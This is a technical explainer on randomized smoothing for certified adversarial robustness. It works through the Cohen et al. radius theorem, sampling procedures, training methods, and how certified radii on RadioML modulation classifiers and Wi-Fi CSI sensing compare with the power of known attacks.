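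A stronger attack can produce a larger certified radius than the clean signal had. An attacker who moves (2, 1) by 2.5 units against w reaches (0.5, −1), where the score is −7.5. The label is now wrong, but the certified radius is 1.5, compared with 1 for the clean signal. Cullen and colleagues conclude from cases like this that the existence of a certificate does not by itself show whether an input has been attacked.

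A certificate becomes informative once the receiver's designer assumes an attack budget ε. Wong and Kolter propose checking whether any point within ε of each new input has a different label. If the method rules this out, no perturbation within the budget can have changed the label. Otherwise, the receiver flags the input. This catches every label-changing perturbation within the budget, which none of the statistical detectors discussed earlier is guaranteed to do. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant when the attacker is known to stay within the certified norm, so the dispute is about whether anyone can know that. For a radio link, the assumption has to come from outside the classifier, for example from limits on the attacker's transmitter power and distance.

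The test also flags some signals that have the right label. With ε = 0.6, an attacker can move (2, 1) by 0.6 towards the boundary. The label is still correct, but the radius at the received point is only 0.4, so the receiver flags it. A clean signal is guaranteed to pass the test after any perturbation within the budget only if its true radius is at least 2ε, or 1.2 here. The same factor of two, or 6 dB, appears in Tramèr's theorem on detectors and classifiers.

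Kim and colleagues also run their check on the received signal. They add noise to 20 copies of the perturbed window and accept the most frequent label if its lead is statistically significant. This gives evidence of the smoothed classifier's label at x′, but the check as they describe it computes no radius, so even a receiver that knew the attack budget could not conclude from it that the clean signal would have had the same label.

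## How does randomized smoothing prove a radius?

Computing a bound on a network's Lipschitz constant requires the network's weights, and the bound can be far too pessimistic for an ordinarily trained network. Randomized smoothing needs neither the weights nor any assumption about the network. It builds a second classifier from the network by adding random noise to the input, and the certified radius applies to this second classifier.

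Write f for the base classifier, for example VT-CNN2, and η for a list of 256 independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest.

The smoothed classifier returns the label that f is most likely to output when random noise is added to the window x. Each label has a fixed probability at x, which a program can only estimate by running f on a finite number of noisy copies.

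A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the original and shifted clouds largely overlap, so the vote shares cannot change much, whatever f is. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against. In a window of 256 numbers, the noise typically has a norm of 16σ, while certified radii rarely exceed 4σ.

### The theorem

Let p_A be the vote share of the leading label at x and p_B the share of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same label at x + δ for every perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

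R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9, 2.33 for 0.99 and 3.09 for 0.999. The radius therefore grows with the amount of noise and with the leading label's share of the vote, as long as f still recognises the signal through the noise.

All the other labels together have a share of 1 − p_A, so p_B cannot be larger than that. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), replacing p_B by 1 − p_A gives the more common form

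R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With p_A = 0.9, the radius is 1.28σ. The simpler formula gives a smaller radius than the full one when the remaining votes are spread across several labels. If the leading label has 60% of the votes and no other label has more than 10%, the full formula gives 0.77σ and the simpler one only 0.25σ. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single label, so the two formulas usually give similar radii.

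### Why the votes cannot change faster

To prove the theorem, Cohen and colleagues work out how far the leading label's share could fall at x + δ, given only its share at x. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ follow two Gaussian distributions with the same spread and with centres that are δ apart. At any point z, the second density divided by the first is

exp( [2 δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖₂²] / (2σ²) ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. With σ = 1 and a perturbation of norm 0.5, a point one unit ahead of x in that direction becomes 1.45 times as likely after the shift, and a point one unit behind becomes 0.54 times as likely.

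The worst possible base classifier gives the leading label to the points whose probability falls by the largest factor when the input shifts by δ. These are the points furthest in the direction opposite δ, added in order until their total probability before the shift is p_A. They form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other region with the same probability before the shift would replace some of these points with equally likely ones from beyond the boundary. Those points have a higher ratio of probability after the shift to probability before it, so the swap would only raise the label's probability after the shift. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

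The half-space's boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud towards that boundary by ‖δ‖₂, so the leading label's share after the shift is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

A share of 0.9 can thus fall to 0.78 under a perturbation of norm 0.5σ, to 0.61 at σ, and to one half at 1.28σ. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The leading label stays ahead as long as its lowest possible share exceeds the runner-up's highest. Setting these two bounds equal and solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives R. The noise in the 255 directions perpendicular to δ has the same distribution before and after the shift, so the number of dimensions does not appear in the formula.

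*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof that connects smoothing with Lipschitz constants. Averaging over Gaussian noise turns any function with values between 0 and 1 into one whose Lipschitz constant is at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. This bound alone guarantees that a share of 0.9 stays above one half only for perturbations with a norm of up to 0.5σ. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the share gives a function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ, and the radius is again 1.28σ. The engineer knows this constant in advance because it depends on the noise, not the network.

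### How tight the radius is

No radius larger than R can be proved from the vote shares at x alone. For any perturbation δ longer than R, Cohen and colleagues use half-spaces to construct a base classifier that has the same vote shares at x but whose smoothed version changes its answer at x + δ. This works in every direction, so the perturbations that can be certified from the vote shares form exactly an ℓ2 ball.

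Earlier guarantees fell short of this limit, giving smaller radii from the same votes. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first one with tools from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's record can affect a published statistic. Bai Li and colleagues improved it using information theory. Cullen and colleagues report that the worst-case approach has performed best of the three.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the smoothed and base classifiers give the same answers, and the theorem gives the exact radius. The classifier in the earlier example, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, has a true radius of 1 at the input (2, 1). With σ = 0.5, the correct label gets Φ(2) ≈ 97.7% of the votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 2 = 1.

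For other classifiers, the true radius can be far larger than R. Cohen and colleagues give an example where the input is a single number. With σ = 1, suppose f returns label B between −0.61 and 0.61 and label A everywhere else. At x = 0, label A gets 54% of the votes, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But A's share is higher at every other input, so the smoothed classifier always returns A and no perturbation can change its answer.

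On real networks, the gap seems moderate. Cohen and colleagues ran a PGD-style attack on a smoothed classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Among images that were correctly classified and certified, the attack changed the label for 17% when its budget was 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% when it was twice the radius. For the remaining 47%, the true radius may be more than twice the certified radius, or the attack may have missed a perturbation that changes the label.

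### Two procedures for counting votes

A program can classify only a finite number of noisy copies, so it has to allow for sampling error. Cohen and colleagues describe one procedure that returns a label and a second that also returns a radius.

PREDICT runs n noisy copies of the input through the base classifier and counts the votes, n_A and n_B, for the top two labels. It then tests whether a fair coin tossed n_A + n_B times could plausibly have produced a split that uneven. If the p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a label other than g(x) is at most α.

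CERTIFY has to estimate the size of the leading label's share and works in three steps.

1. It classifies a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and picks the label with the most votes.
2. It draws n fresh copies, typically 100,000, counts how many receive that label, and computes a lower bound p̲ that is below the true share with probability at least 1 − α.
3. If p̲ is above one half, it returns the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p̲). If not, it abstains.

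The second step needs fresh copies because part of the winning label's lead in the first vote may be due to chance. Suppose two labels each have a true share of exactly one half. For a label fixed in advance, the lower bound exceeds one half with probability at most α. If the program chose the winner and computed the bound from the same votes, either label could produce a false certificate, and the probability of an error could reach 2α. Choosing the wrong label in the first step does not weaken the guarantee, because the fresh votes will usually put p̲ below one half and CERTIFY will abstain.

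The lower bound p̲ is the Clopper–Pearson bound for a binomial proportion. If k of the n fresh copies receive the chosen label, p̲ is the share at which k or more copies would receive it with probability exactly α. When all n copies receive the label, that probability is p̲ⁿ, so p̲ = α^(1/n).

PREDICT's test shows that a label leads, possibly by a tiny margin, but does not certify a radius. Suppose 5,200 of 10,000 copies vote for QPSK and 4,800 for 8PSK. At α = 0.001, PREDICT returns QPSK. CERTIFY, given the same counts in its second step, would find a lower bound of about 0.505 on QPSK's share and a radius of about 0.01σ. With more than two labels, PREDICT can return an answer where CERTIFY finds no radius. If 10 of 20 copies vote for QPSK and each of the other ten modulations gets one vote, PREDICT returns QPSK at α = 0.05 because it leads the runner-up by 10 votes to 1. But the lower bound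 on QPSK's share is only about 0.30, so CERTIFY abstains.

The theorem applies to the smoothed classifier g, which a receiver can only approximate, so a certificate does not guarantee that PREDICT will return a label. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to use a perturbation slightly smaller than R to push the leading share down to just over one half. The label from g would stay the same, but PREDICT would often abstain. Abstentions are less common on clean inputs. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

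### How many copies a radius needs

If all 10,000 votes agree and α is 0.001, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/10,000), or 0.9993, and the radius is 3.2σ, the largest possible with 10,000 copies. If 9,000 of the votes agree, the lower bound is 0.890 and the radius is 1.23σ, close to the 1.28σ that a known share of 0.9 would give. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of copies, all at α = 0.001.

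| Noisy copies | Radius if every vote agrees | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.76σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.23σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ |

The ceiling rises slowly with the number of copies because the tail of a Gaussian shrinks so quickly. When every vote agrees, the lower bound falls short of 1 by about ln(1/α)/n, which is 6.9/n here. Ten times as many copies reduce this shortfall to a tenth, but that increases the radius only slightly. By this formula, a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, roughly twice the rounded figure that Cohen and colleagues give, and 5σ takes about 24 million. More copies also help little when the votes are divided. If the true share is 0.9, no number of copies can bring the radius above 1.28σ, and only a better base classifier or more noise would help.

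Even a very small sample can certify a radius. If all of 20 fresh copies agree at α = 0.05, the lower bound is 0.861 and the radius is 1.08σ. If only 15 agree, the radius is about 0.11σ. These radii rely on a high α, which means up to one run in twenty could return a false radius. At α = 0.001, 20 unanimous votes give a radius of 0.55σ.

*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on a rival method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% is unacceptable where a guarantee must be absolute. Smoothing cannot meet that standard, because no number of noisy copies brings the error rate α to zero. The paper also objects that lowering α takes significantly more copies, on top of the thousands or tens of thousands already needed, but the increase is modest. When all the votes agree, the radius depends on ln(1/α)/n, so reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only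 twice as many copies for the same radius.

### Training a base classifier for noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies inputs correctly under heavy noise. A network trained on clean data usually fails to do this because, in high dimensions, almost all noisy copies lie far from the original input and are unlike anything in the training data. The simplest remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise with the same σ to each training input every time it is used, while keeping the correct label.

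*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows how much it matters to train the base classifier with noise. It lists CIFAR-10 results for earlier smoothing methods that use Laplace or uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise, at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Certified accuracy rose from between 10.2% and 12.8% without noise in training, hardly better than guessing among ten classes, to between 55.7% and 69.8% with it.

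Cohen and colleagues trained in this way with Gaussian noise. The table shows the certified accuracies they reported on ImageNet, in per cent, with 100,000 copies per image and α = 0.001. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 1 covers changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1, or changing 100 colour values by 0.1 each. The radius 0 column gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy without an attack.

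| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros occur where the radius exceeds the ceiling of 3.81σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so accuracy at small radii falls. The 49% at radius 0.5 was notable in 2019 because no certified defence other than smoothing had been shown to work on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 test images, so the sampling error on the 49% is about 4 percentage points either way.

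### Training for a larger radius

Training with noise teaches the network to classify noisy copies of clean inputs, but the smoothed classifier must also give the same label to other inputs near the clean ones. Salman and colleagues therefore combined smoothing with adversarial training. For each training input, they search for the perturbation that most harms the smoothed classifier, add noise to several copies of the perturbed input, and train the base network on those copies.

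The attack has to target the average vote. If F_y(x) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y, the attacker maximises

−log E[ F_y(x + δ + η) ],

where E is the average over the noise. An earlier attempt maximised E[−log F_y(x + δ + η)] instead, and the order of the logarithm and the average makes a large difference. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct label with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 on two noisy copies, and another leaves it with 0.4 on both. The second does more damage to the smoothed classifier, because its average is 0.4 and that of the first is 0.45. Averaging the logarithms gives 3.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so an attacker using that objective would choose the weaker perturbation.

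A program cannot compute the average exactly, so it estimates the average's gradient from a few noisy copies of the input, between one and eight in training. Salman and colleagues used up to 128 copies when they attacked trained classifiers. With a single copy, their attack was weaker than ordinary PGD against the base network, and it grew stronger with more copies. Testing with too few copies would therefore make a smoothed classifier look more robust than it is.

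With this training, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1. Extra training data brought the figure at radius 0.5 to 63%. The certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were higher than the accuracies of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers under attack, which are upper limits on how robust those classifiers could be. Accuracy without an attack sometimes fell slightly. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably smaller certified radii, because it does not prepare the network for noisy copies of attacked inputs.

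Here adversarial training only improves the base classifier, and CERTIFY then computes the radius in the usual way. If the attack used in training misses the worst perturbation, the radius may be smaller, but it is still valid.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, left out the attack and put the radius directly into the training loss. For an input that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, the loss is

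classification loss + λ · max(R₀ − R, 0),

where R₀ is a target radius and λ sets the weight of the second term. With a target of 1, an input with a radius of 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.6λ, while one with a radius of 1.3 incurs none. The term does not apply to misclassified inputs, whose radii would otherwise grow around the wrong label. Because a count of votes does not change smoothly with the network's weights, the program replaces each vote by the probabilities that the network assigns to the labels.

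Zhai and colleagues report that MACER achieves larger average radii than earlier methods and takes 39% less training time than adversarial training on ImageNet. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) is less favourable, reporting a 10–20% gain in average certified radius for more than ten times the training time. The two papers probably use different baselines, since MACER can train faster than adversarial training and still take far longer than simply adding noise to the training data.

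### Using a network that was not trained for noise

An engineer who already has a good network can put a denoiser in front of it instead of retraining it. The program adds noise to the input, the denoiser removes what it can, and the network classifies the result. The certificate remains valid because the theorem holds for any f, and here f is the denoiser and the network together. Unlike the denoisers discussed earlier, this one has to remove the defender's noise rather than the attacker's perturbation. Even an attacker who knows the denoiser and can steer a perturbation through it cannot change the smoothed classifier's label within the certified radius. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues can likewise apply a low-pass filter to I/Q samples after adding noise without reducing the radius, because the filter is also part of f.

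*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the method. Its certified accuracies were almost as high as those of Cohen and colleagues when the engineer had full access to the network while training the denoiser, but lower when the engineer could only query the network. Later versions use diffusion models. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), these versions remove the noise in one pass at a chosen time step, because running the model step by step is slow and lets errors accumulate until the denoised image differs substantially from the clean one.

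Diffusion denoisers have improved smoothing further, according to *LipNeXt*, so the 56% from 2019 should not be taken as the current limit on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. To reduce this time, it trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then uses a separate set of inputs to calibrate how far the predicted radii can be trusted. The calibration method, conformal prediction, normally assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration inputs. CERTIFY doesn't require this assumption, which is an advantage if an attacker may already have altered the input.

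*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation. It approximates the network by a linear function near the input, calculates how the noise spreads through that function, and derives a distribution over the vote shares. The paper claims that this gives higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and makes certification nearly ten times as fast. It also describes its certificates as statistically sound, a claim that deserves close checking because an approximation that overstated the leading class's vote share would also overstate the radius.

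### Other norms in high dimensions

The formula for R does not depend on the number of dimensions, but a fixed ℓ2 radius is less impressive for an image with more pixels. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images also tolerate more noise. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, a network can average blocks of 16 neighbouring pixels, which reduces the noise by a factor of four. An engineer can then use four times the σ and obtain a radius four times as large.

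For other norms, the guarantee can shrink as the dimension grows. When the input has d numbers, an ℓ2 radius of R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d, which is the R/16 given earlier for a window of 256. Gaussian smoothing cannot prove a larger ℓ∞ radius from the vote shares, because a perturbation that changes every number by slightly more than R/√d has an ℓ2 norm above R, and the half-space construction gives a base classifier with the same votes whose smoothed answer changes under that perturbation.

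A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the divisor is about 55. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% accuracy for changes of up to 2/255 in each number by converting an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. The best earlier result was 63.8%, so the conversion can be worthwhile for small changes. But tests of adversarial training usually allow changes of up to 8/255, which corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, Salman and colleagues' classifiers certified only 24% of the images. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, the divisor is 388, so the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of only about a third of 1/255 in each number.

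Replacing the Gaussian with another distribution does not easily solve this problem. If independent noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of d numbers, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of σ/√d. An attacker who raises every number by r shifts the average by r, and a base classifier that relies on the average will respond to the shift. For the noise to hide the shift, σ has to be comparable to r√d. For a unit-energy window of 256 numbers and r = 0.01, σ would have to be about 0.16. The noise would then have a norm of about 2.6 and nearly seven times the signal's energy.

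The ℓ1 norm is more favourable, because a perturbation's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ1 norm. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers every perturbation with an ℓ1 norm below R, whatever the dimension. Other kinds of noise can do better for the ℓ1 norm. When CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained with noise, a method using uniform noise certified 29.2% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with at most 7.1% for earlier methods using Laplace noise.

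## How much attack power have wireless certificates covered?

A certified radius is in the units of the classifier's input, and wireless papers scale their inputs differently, so a radius of 0.59 in one paper can cover a weaker attack than a radius of 0.0032 in another. Comparing a radius with known attacks requires converting it into a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR).

Audio researchers face the same problem. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that a smoothing certificate applies to the space where the defender adds the noise, so a radius for a waveform and a radius for features computed from it are different claims. It recommends that studies report the radius both as a raw number and relative to the signal, along with where the perturbation enters, how the inputs are scaled, and how they are processed after the noise is added.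 The wireless papers discussed below do not give their radii relative to the signal, so the PSRs for their certificates are calculated from their settings.

### Converting votes to decibels

Suppose a receiver adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d real numbers in a window x. The expected energy of the noise is dσ², so the signal-to-noise ratio against the added noise is

S = 10 log₁₀( ‖x‖₂² / (dσ²) ).

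The smoothing theorem gives a radius of R = σz, where z = Φ⁻¹(p_A) depends only on the leading label's share of the votes. Dividing R by the window's norm and using the formula for S to eliminate σ gives

certified PSR = 20 log₁₀(R/‖x‖₂) = 20 log₁₀ z − 10 log₁₀ d − S.

The certified PSR does not depend on the input's scale. With 10,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.001, z is 3.2 and the first term is 10.1 dB. A window of 256 numbers subtracts 24.1 dB, and noise 10 dB below the signal subtracts another 10 dB. The certified PSR is then −24 dB, so the certificate covers perturbations with up to about one 250th of the signal's power. The table gives other cases for the same window size.

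| Signal relative to added noise (S) | Known vote share of 90% | 10,000 unanimous votes | 100,000 unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | −41.9 dB | −34.0 dB | −32.5 dB |
| 10 dB | −31.9 dB | −24.0 dB | −22.5 dB |
| 0 dB | −21.9 dB | −14.0 dB | −12.5 dB |

With z = 3.2 and d = 256, the certified perturbation is always 14 dB weaker than the added noise. If the added noise is as strong as the receiver noise, the certified perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is −14 dB, whatever the SNR. Sadeghi and Larsson's attack caused 100% misclassification at a PNR of about 0 dB. Certifying against that much power would require added noise 25 times as strong as the receiver noise. At an SNR of 10 dB, the added noise would be 4 dB stronger than the signal, and the network would still have to recognise the modulation in nearly every noisy copy.

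Longer windows have a lower certified PSR for the same S. A window of RML2018.01a has 2,048 numbers, eight times as many as one of RML2016.10a, which lowers the certified PSR by 9 dB. But it also contains eight times as much signal, and a classifier that used all of it could tolerate up to eight times the noise power, which would cancel the reduction.

The modulations also limit how large a radius a useful classifier can certify. If two windows are a distance D apart and get different labels, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D, because the certified regions would then overlap. At least one radius is therefore no larger than D/2. Maroto and colleagues found that a perturbation at −20 dB can turn a QAM16 signal into a QAM64 signal. A classifier that labels both windows in such a pair correctly cannot certify both at a PSR above −26 dB, so it cannot certify both at the −24 dB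 in the example.

The limit on certified radii is higher for other pairs of modulations. An attacker can turn an ideal 8PSK signal into QPSK by rotating each symbol by 22.5° in one direction or the other. This requires a PSR of about −8 dB, so the certified radii of the original and altered windows cannot both exceed −14 dB.

### The scale of the RadioML windows

Two papers apply smoothing to RML2016.10a, both with σ = 0.001. This noise has a norm of about 0.016 over a window of 256 numbers. If the windows had unit energy, as O'Shea and West describe, the noise would be 36 dB below the signal. Based on other published numbers, however, the window norm seems to be about 0.1.

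Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler used the same dataset and equate a change of 0.002 in every number of the input with a perturbation 10 dB below the signal. That perturbation has a norm of 0.032, so the signal's norm must be about 0.10.

The filtered-smoothing paper by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues lists the signal-to-perturbation ratio after filtering for each modulation, along with how much power the filter removed from the signal and from the perturbation. Undoing the filter's effect gives ratios of 14.6 to 16.0 dB before filtering, with an average of 15.1 dB. If every window had unit energy and every perturbation had the same norm, the ratio would be the same for every modulation. The paper does not state the budget used for these figures, but a budget of 0.015, which it uses elsewhere, would imply a window norm of 0.085 at the average ratio.

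Dividing each window by the sum of its 128 amplitudes would produce numbers like these. A signal of constant amplitude would then have a norm of 1/√128, or 0.088, and all other signals would have slightly larger norms. GFSK and wideband FM, which have constant amplitude, do have the lowest ratios, along with one AM signal.

With a window norm of 0.1, noise with σ = 0.001 is 16 dB below the signal. The PSRs below for RML2016.10a assume this norm. If the windows had unit energy instead, each PSR would be 20 dB lower.

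### A vote without a radius

Kim and colleagues use noise in both training and testing. They add k noisy copies of every window to the training set. With k = 10, the networks trained at σ = 0.001 and σ = 0.005 were more accurate than the original network at every PNR tested, while stronger noise reduced accuracy. The best σ was larger for stronger perturbations. With σ fixed at 0.001, adding more copies improved accuracy under attack but made training take longer.

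Kim and colleagues attribute the lack of any loss at small σ to the size of the training set. VT-CNN2 has far more weights than there are training windows, so even noisy copies of existing examples help. The harm from stronger noise is also consistent with a window norm of 0.1, because noise at σ = 0.01 would have a norm of 0.16 and be stronger than the signal. In a window of unit energy, the same noise would be 16 dB below the signal and weaker than the noise already present at an SNR of 10 dB. All these results are accuracies under particular attacks, so, like results for adversarial training, they don't guarantee accuracy under other attacks.

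The paper calls the test-time step a certified defence. It is the PREDICT procedure of Cohen and colleagues, with 20 noisy copies and a network trained with k = 20 and σ = 0.001. Kim and colleagues describe two windows, both QAM64 signals under attack:

- The attacker wanted the first window classified as QAM16. Fourteen noisy copies were labelled QAM64 and six QAM16. The p-value is 0.115, so at 95% confidence the receiver abstains, although the majority was right.
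- The attacker wanted the second classified as 8PSK. All 20 copies were labelled QAM64, and the receiver accepts that label.

When only two labels get votes, the receiver needs at least 15 of the 20 votes to go to the same label. A 15-to-5 split gives a p-value of 0.041.

The paper reports no radius, but its 20 unanimous votes would be enough to certify one if separate copies had already been used to pick the label. At α = 0.05, the radius would be 1.08σ, or 0.0011, which gives a certified PSR of about −39 dB. At an SNR of 10 dB, the PNR would be −29 dB, so the certificate would cover perturbations with up to about 1/800 of the noise power. At α = 0.001, the radius would halve and the PSR would fall to −45 dB.

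The 14 to 6 vote certifies no radius because the lower bound on QAM64's share is just below one half. More copies could determine the label. If the true share is 70%, a typical vote on 100 copies is 70 to 30, with a p-value below 0.0001. But the radius for a 70% share could not exceed 0.52σ, or −46 dB, however many copies voted. For the unanimous window, 100,000 votes in agreement would raise the certified PSR to −28 dB at α = 0.001.

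Kim and colleagues do not report how many windows in the whole test set the receiver would accept, reject or mislabel. They also do not say whether the attacker computed the perturbations for the original network or for the one trained with noise.

### Filtering before or after the noise

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues do compute radii. Their receiver can apply its low-pass filter before or after adding noise, and the paper has a theorem for each order. If the filter comes after the noise, it is part of the base classifier and the radius stays at σz. If it comes before, the radius is divided by the filter's Lipschitz constant L, because filtering can increase the distance between two inputs by up to a factor of L. The paper's Butterworth filter has an L of 1, so the radius is σz in either order.

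Zhang, Zhong and colleagues remark that a smaller L can increase certified robustness, though it usually reduces certified accuracy somewhat. A filter that halved every amplitude would double the radius, but it would also halve the signal without changing the added noise, which lowers S by 6 dB. Doubling σ without a filter would have the same result.

A filter placed after the noise can help in another way, by removing some of the defender's added noise. This noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, and a second-order Butterworth filter with its cut-off at index 20 (index 64 would let everything through) passes only about 34% of it. Most of the signal's energy lies below index 15 and gets through. With the filter, the receiver could therefore add up to 4.6 dB more noise without increasing the amount that reaches the network, and the certified PSR would rise by the same amount. In the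 conversion formula, this is like reducing d from 256 to about 88. The actual benefit may be smaller, since a network trained on noisy windows can learn to ignore the frequencies that contain only noise.

The choice of cut-off suggests that the filter does not help mainly by removing the perturbation. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that the filter removes a larger share of an FGSM perturbation than of the signal only when the cut-off is below about 15. The average losses given earlier, 1.94 dB for signals and 2.47 dB for perturbations, are for a cut-off of 5, according to the published version of their paper. For classification they chose 20, which gave the highest accuracy, although at that cut-off the filter removes similar shares of both. Accuracy was also higher when the network had trained on filtered signals than when the filter was added without retraining. Retraining may therefore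 account for most of the benefit.

Filtering combined with added noise raised accuracy by an average of 19.37% under FGSM attacks and 18.21% under PGD attacks. Adversarial training and noisy training data also helped against the weakest attack, which had a budget of 0.005, but only the filtered classifier still gained accuracy against stronger ones. An attacker who knew about this defence would take gradients through the filter and average them over the added noise, but the paper describes no such attack.

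Zhang, Zhong and colleagues computed their certificates with σ = 0.001, 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, which limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 0.0032, and the certified PSR to about −30 dB. The paper's attack budgets range from 0.005 to 0.03. The smallest is 1.6 times the maximum radius, or 4 dB more power, and the largest is nine times that radius, or 19 dB more. These figures treat the budgets as ℓ2 norms, as the paper defines them. If the budgets instead limit the change to each input value, as is usual for FGSM, the gap is 28 to 43 dB. In both cases, the certificates cover none of the tested attacks, and the gains of 19.37% and 18.21% are purely empirical.

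The ceiling is somewhat uncertain because the paper at one point calls 0.001 the variance of the noise, not its standard deviation. The paper gives 0.01 and 0.02 as examples of radii at which it measures certified accuracy. If 0.001 is the standard deviation, a radius of 0.01 is 10σ, and certifying it would take about 10²⁴ unanimous votes. If 0.001 is the variance, the standard deviation would be 0.032, the ceiling would be 0.10, and both radii would be possible.

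But if σ is a variance, the noise would have a norm of 0.5, five times that of a signal with a norm of 0.1, and no classifier could be expected to work. The variance reading makes sense only if the windows have unit energy, in which case the certified PSR could reach −20 dB. However, the paper's theorem treats σ as a standard deviation, and the signal-to-perturbation ratios are evidence against unit energy. A ceiling of −30 dB therefore seems more likely, although the published numbers are not enough to confirm it.

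It is also unclear whether the filter improves the certificates. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues compare base classifiers trained in the ordinary way, with adversarial training at two budgets, with noise, and with noise followed by the filter, and they certify them all with the same added noise. They state in the abstract that filtered smoothing significantly outperforms plain smoothing, and in the conclusion that it achieves higher certified accuracy. But in discussing this experiment, they write that plain smoothing "consistently outperforms other models", and they say only that the filtered version beats the adversarially trained classifiers. A lack of improvement would not be surprising at σ = 0.001, because the added noise is already weak and the filter has little to remove.

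Certifying the largest attack budget, 0.03, with 10,000 votes would require a σ of at least 0.0094, at which the noise would be about 3.5 dB stronger than the signal. Of the noise levels Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tried, σ = 0.001 gave the best compromise between accuracy and radius, and Kim and colleagues found that accuracy fell at about σ = 0.01. Training methods that enlarge the radius, such as those of Salman and colleagues or Zhai and colleagues, might narrow the gap, but neither wireless paper tests them.

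### Certificates for Wi-Fi sensing

A Wi-Fi receiver uses known pilot symbols to estimate how the channel scales and rotates the signal on each subcarrier. These estimates, called channel state information (CSI), change when someone moves in the room. A classifier can use them to recognise who a person is or what they are doing, even if they carry no device. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025, revised 2026) benchmarks attacks and defences on such classifiers.

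The benchmark has five networks, ranging from a plain fully connected one to a transformer, and four datasets. The NTU-Fi and CSI-Bench collections each supply two datasets, one for recognising activities and one for identifying people. An NTU-Fi input covers 3 antennas, 114 subcarriers and 250 packets, or 85,500 numbers. A CSI-Bench input covers one antenna, 56 subcarriers and 250 packets, or 14,000 numbers.

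Without a defence, activity recognition was much more vulnerable than identification. At a PSR of −40 dB, white-box attacks on activity recognition succeeded in 3.0% of cases on NTU-Fi and 13.2% on CSI-Bench. At −10 dB, they succeeded in about 59% of cases on both datasets, while attacks on identification succeeded in 11.4% on NTU-Fi and 1.4% on CSI-Bench.

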